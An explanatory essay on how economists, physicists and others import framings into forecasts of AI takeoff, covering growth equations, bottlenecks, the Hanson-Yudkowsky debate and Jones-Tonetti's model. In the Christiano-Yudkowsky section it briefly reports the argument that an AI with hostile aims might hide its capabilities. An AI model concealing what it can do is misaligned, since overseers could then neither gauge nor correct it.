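# How Forecasters' Home Disciplines Shape Their Predictions of AI Takeoff

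## What AI takeoff means and how an analogy becomes a forecast

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued about it since the 1960s and still disagree about how long it would last and how smoothly it would go. Many of them argue from the field they know best. Economists write growth equations, physicists think of chain reactions, biologists look at how humans evolved, and computer scientists reason about programs that improve programs. Each of these is an imported framing, which is a model or comparison taken from one field and used to predict the course of AI. A forecaster's home discipline is the field they trained in, which may differ from the field they work in now.

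Some recent models of takeoff define clearly when it starts and ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying restraint in AI development, takeoff starts with an AI model that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

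The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably leave human intelligence far behind. In Good's view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

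In the third step, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good took for granted that the design step repeats, with the first machine building a second, the second a third, and so on. But repetition alone doesn't produce an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor gains 10 points, and each later gain is half the one before. Each machine is better than the last, as Good's argument requires, but none reaches 120. An intelligence explosion in the full sense is a takeoff in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Concluding that one will happen requires a further premise about how much each round improves the machines and how long it takes.

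The engineer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. If so, the gap between human-level intelligence and ultraintelligence is small. But this is a guess, and the three-step argument doesn't support it.

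### When it starts, how fast it runs, whether it jumps

People who say they expect a "fast takeoff" may mean any of three things, and a forecaster can hold a different view on each.

One question is when takeoff will arrive, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as arrival, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND. They discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Neither date is much help in predicting what happens next, because a takeoff can be gradual or abrupt whether it comes early or late. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* even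 argues that an early start makes a slow, continuous takeoff more likely, though it grants that the same takeoff would look safer if it came later.

Takeoffs also differ in speed. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified them by how long they take. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives his categories as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. By that standard, the 18-month takeoff is only moderate.

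The third matter is smoothness, or whether progress avoids discontinuities, which are jumps well above the earlier trend. Progress can be very fast without one. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

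Whether a takeoff looks smooth also depends on what people measure. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of this dispute, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the growth rate is the same.

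### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a testable definition of "slow takeoff". A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. The essay on the dispute puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore involve growth at a rate that no large economy has ever sustained for long. It counts as slow because several years of plainly abnormal growth would give warning before the fastest growth.

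Christiano reasons that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, someone will probably have built a slightly worse one, and that one will already be worth a lot of money. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, doubts that the weaker AI would earn much before the powerful one arrives. He argues that regulators can keep useful systems off the market for years, and that an AI with hostile aims might hide what it can do. Economic output could then stay on trend until shortly before the end, regardless of progress in the laboratories. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

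*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a smooth technology can fail the test even without regulators or deception. It splits the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. If, for illustration, the ordinary part stays at 100 while the AI part starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, total output goes from 101 to 110, to 200, to 1,100. The first one-year doubling begins when the economy is only about a tenth larger than at the start, and no four-year doubling has come before it, even though the AI part followed a steady exponential throughout. Christiano's test is a good measure of how much economic warning the world gets, but it can mislead about whether the technology itself jumped.

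### The parts of an analogy

An analogy used for forecasting has a source case, some features that the forecaster maps from it onto AI, and an assumption that the prediction depends on. In the claim that AI will spread gradually because the Industrial Revolution did, the source case is industrialization. The mapped features are that many people invent many things and that each invention helps make others possible. These features imply gradual spread only if invention continues at roughly a human pace, an assumption that Good's argument puts in doubt.

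A joke in the essay on the Christiano dispute shows what happens when nothing connects an analogy to the prediction drawn from it. It argues that AI will be slow because a computer case is a hard shell, which makes AI like a turtle, and turtles are slow. The likeness is real, but it has nothing to do with what makes turtles slow. The same essay describes "reference class tennis", in which one side cites the Industrial Revolution, the other cites the atomic bomb, and they never settle the argument. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to predict from, and forecasters can find one to support nearly any conclusion about takeoff.

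*Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, a law review article about how judges and lawyers reason from precedent, argues that people perceive similarity before they reason from it, but that what they perceive depends on their knowledge, training and experience. If this also holds for AI forecasters, an economist and a biologist could sincerely see different likenesses in the same system, and so compare it to different cases. Because the article is about law, it offers only a possible explanation for differences among AI forecasts and does not measure the effect.

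An analogy is also less reliable when the new case is less like the known ones. In Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, one speaker says that after watching many humans sleep, you can expect the next human to sleep about eight hours, but you should be less sure about a cat. Plato, the other speaker, objects that every manager of a late software project will say theirs is as different from other projects as a cat is from a human. The first speaker calls such managers fools, which may be fair but doesn't explain how to tell when a case really is new.

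### Hanson and Yudkowsky, November 2008

Two bloggers had already fought over this ground at length. Robin Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University; Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect their posts. ("Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.)

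Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Hanson thought the nearest real case was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s most of the funding was gone and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should do better.

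Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting", and the two began arguing about method. In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", on 19 November, Hanson rejected the idea that one must choose between surface analogies and a true inside view. To work out what a hammer costs to carry, for example, you need its volume and mass, while whether it would look good on a wall depends on its texture and color. Each description leaves out details that don't matter for its purpose, and neither is deeper than the other. Hanson claimed that the study of innovation and economic growth supplies suitable abstractions for the creation of machine minds, which in those terms is relevantly similar to the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry.

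Yudkowsky replied the next day with "Whence Your Abstractions?", arguing that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under one word nearly settles the argument before it starts. He distinguished two ways of grouping things. You can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other humans have, or because you know what coniine, the poison in hemlock, does to the junction between nerve and muscle, even if you have never seen anyone drink it. The hammer example depends on the second way. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume and mass but is still a nuisance to carry, which you notice only by picturing yourself putting it in the toolkit. Yudkowsky asked whether "things that do sudden growth speedups" was really the root of Hanson's category.

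Hanson answered in the comments that everything is new at some point, and people always make sense of new things with concepts they formed from old ones. The concepts of growth economics had at least survived decades of use by thousands of researchers, while Yudkowsky's preferred concept, optimization (roughly, the ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities), had not.

Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about the other. Hanson's list of transitions does rest on a prior judgement that growth rates are the thing to compare. Yudkowsky's causal story also needs concepts from somewhere, and there is some value in concepts that thousands of economists have tested on human economies. But people did the research in all of those economies, so the tests can't settle the dispute, which was about whether the same regularities hold once machines do it.

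### One equation for all the framings

Yudkowsky also gave, in a hurried comment, a picture that turns easily into mathematics. A laborer pushes a wheelbarrow at constant speed, and its position plots as a straight line. Now let the wheelbarrow's speed be proportional to how far it has already gone. The line becomes an exponential. A small generalization covers the cases in between and beyond:

dx/dt = a·x^p

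Here x is what the forecaster wants to track, such as AI capability or economic output, and dx/dt is how quickly it is growing. The constant a sets the pace. The returns exponent, p, sets how strongly growth depends on the current level of x. When x doubles, dx/dt is multiplied by 2^p. The wheelbarrow at constant speed has p = 0, and the one whose speed rises in proportion to x has p = 1. Ord, who writes the exponent as r, says economists commonly use this form. By 1985, computer scientists were using similar differential equations to model intelligence explosions.

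Start x at 1 and set a to 0.693 a year, the rate at which an exponential doubles every year. Then, for any p other than 1, x after t years is [1 + (1 − p)·a·t]^(1/(1 − p)). Small changes in p have large effects:

| Returns exponent | x after 10 years | Time to double again | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | about 190 | 21 months | grows forever, each doubling slower |
| p = 1 | 1,024 | 12 months | doubles every year |
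| p = 1.1 | about 135,000 | under 4 months | reaches infinity after 14.4 years |

When p is 1.1, the first doubling takes a little under a year and each later one takes about 7% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 14.4 years. The date at which such a curve reaches infinity is called a finite-time singularity, and the equation must fail by then. Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes a real quantity would reach infinity.

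A forecaster who argues only that the exponent p exceeds 1 hasn't said much about the coming decade. At p = 1.01, the singularity is 144 years away, and after ten years x is about 1,300, not far from the 1,024 that plain exponential growth would give.

All these curves are also smooth. At p = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a four-year doubling leads to a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. World output on that path would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff and reach infinity eight years after the four-year doubling began.

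Ord adds that real improvement comes in rounds, which the equation leaves out. Someone or something has to design, train and test each new system, and Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If that time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fits before any given date, so x can't become infinite, however much each round adds. Even without a singularity, growth can still accelerate and become extremely fast. With p = 2 and rounds of fixed length, it is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

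Growth can also run into a ceiling. This is usually written as dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/K), which behaves like an exponential while x is small and flattens as x nears K, producing an S-curve. With the same starting point and a ceiling of 1,000, x reaches 31 after five years, while the exponential reaches 32. After ten years the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768. With only five years of data, you could hardly tell the two apart. A high enough ceiling is also little reassurance, since Ord points out that a runaway curve might fit for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capabilities before it levels off.

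Growth can also depend on a threshold. Feedback below it is too weak to sustain growth, but above it growth takes off, so a small push across the threshold can set off rapid growth. Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast had this shape. He wrote that if you fit curves to the history of optimization and apply them to an AI that works on improving itself, the result is either flat or "FOOM", depending on which side of a threshold the AI falls.

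Most of the imported framings amount to claims about p, a threshold or a ceiling. Economists who expect bottlenecks think p will stay below 1, or that the tasks AI can't speed up will impose a ceiling. Economists whose models allow an explosion think p can rise above 1 once machines supply the research labor. Critical mass, from nuclear physics, is a threshold, and so is the small biological difference that is supposed to separate chimpanzees from people. Physical limits on computation are a ceiling. For computer scientists who study self-improving programs, the outcome depends almost entirely on p, which reflects how hard the next improvement is to make after the easy ones are gone.

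## Economists who expect bottlenecks and slow adoption

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electric power, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all spread through the economy in that time, and none moved growth far from 2% for long. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Charles Jones (2025) suggested that because ideas get harder to find, the economy may need a stream of great inventions just to keep growing at its usual rate, and AI may simply be the next one.

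Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, regards this as the worst case and expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years. Economists who predict gradual change argue that the slow-improving parts of the economy limit the gains from the fast-improving parts, and that people take decades to reorganize their work around a new technology. They can still expect AI to keep improving and to matter a great deal eventually.

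### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet needs the same four players for the same half hour as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces many times more than before. Concert halls still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts get more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It also affects growth, because as factory goods get cheaper, a larger share of spending goes to services that are slow to improve, and those services increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows.

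Computers seem to fit this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computing equipment fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years. Prices dropped faster than the quantity of computing grew.

A weak link, or bottleneck, is a task that limits the whole process because AI speeds it up little. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of development on this idea in 1993, partly because of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened its rubber seals. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares the economy to a car whose speed is limited by the parts that can't withstand 300 miles an hour, even though other parts can.

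### What happens when machines do 90% of the tasks

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If it is above 1, an economy can do without some tasks as long as it has enough of the others, but if it is below 1, every task is essential. An elasticity of 0.5 is easy to work with because total output is then the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals.

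Suppose that 100 people work on ten equally important tasks, ten people on each, and each person produces one unit a day. Each task has an output of 10, so total output, calculated as the harmonic mean of the task outputs, is also 10. Now suppose machines provide unlimited output on nine of the tasks at no cost, while the tenth task still produces 10. The reciprocals of the nine unlimited outputs are zero, so the average reciprocal is one tenth of 1/10, or 1/100, and total output rises tenfold to 100.

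So far, the 90 people whose tasks the machines took over have stayed where they were, where they add nothing. If they all move to the last task, its output rises from 10 to 100 and total output reaches 1,000, a hundred times what it was at the start. More generally, if a fraction f of the tasks still needs people, output is 1/f times its old level before anyone moves and 1/f² times its old level afterwards:

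| Tasks that still need people | Rise in output if workers stay put | Rise in output if they all move |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| none | no limit | no limit |

Output stays finite until machines can do the last task, however good they are at the rest. But the increases in output in the table are enormous, and their effect on annual growth depends on how long automation takes. A tenfold increase over ten years means growth of about 26% a year, and a hundredfold increase means about 58%. Over fifty years, the same increases mean about 5% and 10% a year.

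Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use this point against the bottleneck argument. They accept that partial automation raises output once rather than permanently speeding up growth. But they think the rise is so large that it would probably produce explosive growth, usually defined as around 30% a year, unless it took much longer than a decade. A forecast of gradual change therefore requires both bottlenecks and slow automation, or a very low elasticity of substitution between tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 90% of tasks raises output only 2.7 times if the displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, and 27 times if they all do.

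### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the weak-link argument and sets the elasticity at 0.3. Software is about 2% of US GDP, and in the paper's preliminary calculations, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer, even at an elasticity of 0.5. Unlimited output from all cognitive work, which the paper values at a third of GDP, would add 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and less than 20% at 0.3. These calculations assume that displaced workers don't move to other work, so they understate the gains that would follow if they did.

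The full model lets automation spread. Firms do each task with people or machines, whichever costs less. When a firm switches to machines, the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people do.

To estimate how much automation has mattered, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950. No official series exists, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate the share automated at different dates. The estimated share for US private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, with machines taking over a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Combining these estimates with official data on output, capital and labor, they found that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation had stopped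 spreading in 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

They then run the model forward with a feedback loop, in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the added output pays for more research. In their cautious scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under steady growth. In their fast scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

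In the cautious scenario, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3% of tasks stay human forever. Anyone who expects this kind of takeoff can therefore put off deciding whether AI will ever do every job.

Jones and Tonetti also give a simplified version of their model, equivalent to dx/dt = a·x^p, where the returns exponent p is about 0.95 in the cautious scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. In the fast scenario, with growth starting at 4.2%, the simple equation reaches infinity after 23 years, but the full model takes about 40 because weak links slow growth. Growth doesn't fade in the cautious scenario, despite the lower exponent, because the model's population also grows by 1% a year. Growth would eventually approach 19% a year, but extremely slowly.

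Their approximate formula for the exponent shows which assumptions produce the forecast:

p ≈ (0.5% + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / 3%

The 0.5% is their guess at how fast people improve at the tasks they still do, and the 3% is the starting growth rate of total output. With an elasticity of 0.3 and an automation rate of 1.7% a year, p is close to 1. Raising the automation rate to 4% raises p to about 2. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the automation rate still at 1.7%, p is 1.3, which is enough for an eventual explosion. Most published estimates of how easily capital replaces labor range from 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity for individual tasks must be lower, because firms can also change which tasks they automate.

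The automation rate is less secure. If the true historical rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called these estimates the key "weak link" in their results. In that draft the exponent was above 1 even in the main scenario, and output in 2060 was 19% higher than with steady growth. By March the exponent had dropped below 1 and the gain was 13%. The revision changed the eventual outcome from an explosion to steady growth, but hardly changed the forecast for the next 35 years.

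In Jones's May 2026 slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the fast scenario reaches 13% a year, up from almost 10% in the March paper. Jones's summary was that growth could indeed explode, but slowly.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, asks how much AI will add to US productivity within ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. If firms find a cheaper way to do some tasks, the theorem implies that productivity in the whole economy rises by the average saving multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP. For example, a 10% saving on tasks that make up 5% of GDP raises productivity by 0.5%.

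The estimate begins with research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy. Research on computer vision suggests that automating about 23% of that work would pay for itself within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of tasks, a figure Acemoglu also cited in Fortune (2024). In experiments, AI tools saved about 27% of labor costs, or about 15% of total costs, which include equipment and other expenses. Saving 15% on 4.6% of the economy raises productivity by about 0.7%.

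Acemoglu then lowers the figure, because the experiments mostly covered easy tasks with a clear standard for a good result. His final estimate is about 0.55% over the decade, or about 0.06 percentage points a year. GDP would rise more, by 1% to 1.5%, because higher productivity also attracts investment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still held these estimates in June 2026.

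Others have used the same framework with different inputs and got much larger estimates. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.7 points a year. According to *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, Anthropic got 0.7 to 1.8 points, or 12 to 30 times Acemoglu's figure, from data on how people use its model Claude. The formula only multiplies its inputs, so nearly all of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI can do profitably and how much it saves on each.

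Hulten's theorem is also an approximation that holds for small changes, and a takeoff would be a large one. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that very large gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubted was near. His estimate is therefore a forecast of the economy without such a system. Someone could accept every step of it and still expect an intelligence explosion if they thought general AI would arrive within the decade.

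### The dynamo, the computer and the J-curve

People may take a long time to use a technology well, even when it can already do the job. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which compared computers with electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many just replaced the steam engine with one big motor, and gained little.

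The large productivity gains from electricity came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter, single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and it didn't pay to scrap an old one that still worked, so American manufacturing saw these gains only in the 1920s.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes how long electricity and computers took to spread. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, and electricity overtook steam as the main source of power in the US economy in 1920. Intel released the microprocessor in 1971, but manufacturers sold only 20 million personal computers in 1990. Electric lighting and the family computer each took about 30 years to reach half of households. In 1987 the economist Robert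 Solow joked that you could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the gains didn't show up clearly until the 1990s. Computers also needed spreadsheets, databases and people who knew how to use them.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, and colleagues call the general pattern a productivity J-curve. For example, a company with 100 employees who make 100 units a day might buy an AI system and move ten of them to redesigning the work. Output would fall to 90 units a day and measured productivity would fall by 10%, even though the ten are building something valuable that the statistics leave out. If the redesign later lets the same 100 employees make 130 units a day, productivity jumps, and part of the jump is a return on the earlier, uncounted work. On a graph, this fall and rise looks like a J. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the US was moving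 from the investment phase to the "harvest phase" (Fortune, 2026).

The J-curve makes it hard to test the diffusion argument while a technology is new. Weak productivity figures might mean that AI isn't worth much, or that companies are busy preparing to use it. If the figures don't rise after a decade or more of investment, the second explanation becomes hard to believe.

The dynamo is a better analogy than most that forecasters borrow from their home disciplines, because David explained why factories were slow to adopt electric motors. People had to invent new layouts, learn new skills and wait for old buildings to wear out. Applying this explanation to AI assumes that people will still do most of the reorganizing. Unlike motors, AI could design a new workflow or train staff to use it. It would have less effect on how long a building lasts or how quickly a regulator acts.

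The speed of diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, is also better evidence about GDP than about what AI can do. The companies that build AI can use each new model in their own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or construction firms to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere could limit their money and equipment, but it wouldn't stop a takeoff that happened mostly inside a few laboratories.

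### Why the two camps talk past each other

People who expect a fast takeoff have mostly found Jones and Tonetti's paper unconvincing. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks this is because little in the model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognized all its parts ten years ago. Coey considers the model a reasonable way to measure automation's past effects. But AI optimists believe the last few years broke with the past, so a projection fitted to earlier decades gives them no reason to change their minds.

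One of several changes Coey suggests is to let inventors target the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a new idea improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, so inventors can't concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. This is a serious omission, because by the economists' own reasoning those tasks command the highest prices and offer inventors the largest rewards. But inventors had the same incentive between 1950 and 2023, so the historical rate of automation already includes whatever they achieved by following it. The data can't show whether AI will make them much more successful at this.

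Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. In the example with ten tasks, if digital workers could do the last task and their number doubled every year, total output would also double every year. But machines would then be able to do every task, and Jones and Tonetti already agree that growth explodes in that case. The two sides share the same theory here and disagree about when machines will be able to do every task.

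In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human worker at general labor around 2030 and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor argues that once humans do none of the weak-link tasks, the elasticity Jones relies on will stop mattering, and limits such as energy will constrain growth instead. Jones and Tonetti think people will still do some tasks for several decades, such as sitting with a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Their data end in 2023 or earlier, so they can't be used to determine when robots will be able to do these things. Bayesian Investor gets the 2030 date by extending the trend in cognitive benchmarks to physical work, which is a large step.

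Coey also points out that the model treats all ideas alike. In the model, an idea for a better AI does no more to produce new ideas than any other idea does, which excludes AI that improves itself. Coey doesn't offer a rival quantitative model, and grants that "it takes a model to beat a model".

### Automating the researchers

The hardest objection for the economists to answer is that past automation never replaced researchers. Looms replaced weavers and computers replaced clerks, but people still had to invent better looms and computers. If AI can do the inventing, 150 years of 2% growth may be a poor guide to future growth, because the number of human researchers limited growth throughout that period. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* similarly criticizes Acemoglu's estimate for setting aside, almost in passing, AI's effect on research, which may be AI's most important effect on the economy.

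Jones replies that many earlier inventions, such as better scientific instruments and later computers, also automated parts of research, yet growth stayed near 2%. Research is also a chain of tasks with weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI did 90% of the tasks in research and the ten-task example applied, research output would rise between tenfold and a hundredfold and then stop rising. Computer scientists know a similar limit as Amdahl's law.

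This argument is a good answer to people who expect an explosion just because AI helps researchers. It is much weaker if AI replaces researchers completely, since there is no record of that happening in any economy. Jones takes the possibility seriously. In the 2025 talk, Jones described giving OpenAI's o1 Pro model a problem that usually took an hour or two at the whiteboard. After five minutes, the model returned five pages of equations with the right answer, and Jones wondered whether AI could do the whole job two, five or ten years from now.

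Jones and Tonetti's model allows machines to take over research, but only at the same pace as other work. It uses a single automation process for both goods and ideas, so in their forecasts AI can't replace the last researcher before it replaces the last kindergarten teacher. Whether growth can explode much sooner than they predict depends largely on whether research can be fully automated before other work.

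## Economists whose growth models allow an explosion

Economists have also made the most careful formal case for explosive growth. Charles Jones, whose model with Tonetti puts a possible explosion decades away, co-wrote one of the central papers. Growth has sped up enormously over human history, and these economists use a theory of where ideas come from to explain why that could happen again.

### Hanson's growth modes

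In the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson compared the arrival of machine minds to the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The numbers behind this comparison are older. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million B.C. and found that three periods of steady exponential growth describe them well:

| Growth mode | Start of dominance | Time for output to double |
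|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million B.C. | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 B.C. | 909 years |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years |
| The next mode, if the pattern holds | probably within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |

The figure for industry looks odd because the world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In this fit, which Hanson prefers, industry is still gradually replacing the older economy. A simpler fit gives 15 years for the current mode, but it needs an extra mode that doubles every 58 years and matches nothing obvious in history.

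Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones did. Farming economies doubled about 250 times as fast as foraging ones, and industry doubles about 140 times as fast as farming. Foraging economies, in turn, doubled about 150 times as fast as animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years before humans appeared. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives the range in the table. Hanson called it a "remarkably precise estimate", but it is precise only because the three ratios happen to be similar. The date of the next transition is much vaguer, at 1976 or 1996 by one way of counting doublings and 2067 or 2075 by another.

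Within each of Hanson's growth modes, the returns exponent p is 1. A transition to a new mode raises a, the constant that sets the growth rate, so output grows extremely fast but does not reach infinity in finite time.

Ten years later, Hanson explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* why machines might start the next mode. Improving one small sector can't speed up the whole economy much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than 10% of US GDP. But wages are about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a substitute for human labor would affect almost everything. Hanson pictures tasks as a landscape and machines as a sea that has crept up the shore for centuries. If many human jobs lie on a wide plateau of similar height, a small further rise would flood them all at once.

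Hanson predicted in the article that the economy would then double in a week to a month. But the article proposes a speedup of 60 to 250 times, which would cut a 15-year doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Only the earlier figure of 6.3 years gives roughly a week to a month.

Hanson doubts that an intelligence explosion would cause such an acceleration in growth. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he points out that people can imagine thousands of feedback loops, while history contains perhaps five accelerations of this size, even counting the growth of brains and genomes. He proposes a simpler feedback loop. Factories can double their stock of equipment in weeks or months, but nobody can produce workers that quickly. If factories could also make substitutes for workers, output would rise in proportion to equipment, and Hanson thinks the economy could double every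 month or so. Economists call this an AK model, after the equation Y = A·K, where Y is output, A is technology and K is capital. It doesn't require intelligence beyond the human level. But a factory can double its equipment that fast only because mines, power stations and suppliers already exist, so monthly doubling of the whole economy is a much stronger claim.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

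Michael Kremer, the economist behind the weak-link theory, combined two older ideas in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and proposed a reason why growth sped up. The first is Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows to the limit technology can support, so better farming leads to more people but doesn't make them richer. The second is that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of those ideas.

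Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to population itself, or dP/dt = a·P², so the returns exponent is 2.

Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back to one million B.C. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 B.C., by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by about 2% a year. Over the whole period, annual growth rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people.

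Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 B.C., melting ice raised the seas and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. By 1500, the four regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area, and so presumably by starting population. The Old World was ahead, the Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, and mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the means to make fire. If population had no effect on technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. The result is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and Tasmania differs from Eurasia in many ways besides population.

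The acceleration ended in the twentieth century because people had fewer children as they got richer. More output no longer led to more people, and so no longer led to more inventors. If AI systems can invent things, more output can lead to more inventors again, and can do so much faster than when inventors had to be born and raised.

### The idea-production equation

Kremer's simplest model assumes that ideas come in direct proportion to people. A more general equation, which Kremer adapted from work by Jones, allows for other possibilities:

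dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate by only 41%, perhaps because many researchers duplicate one another's work.

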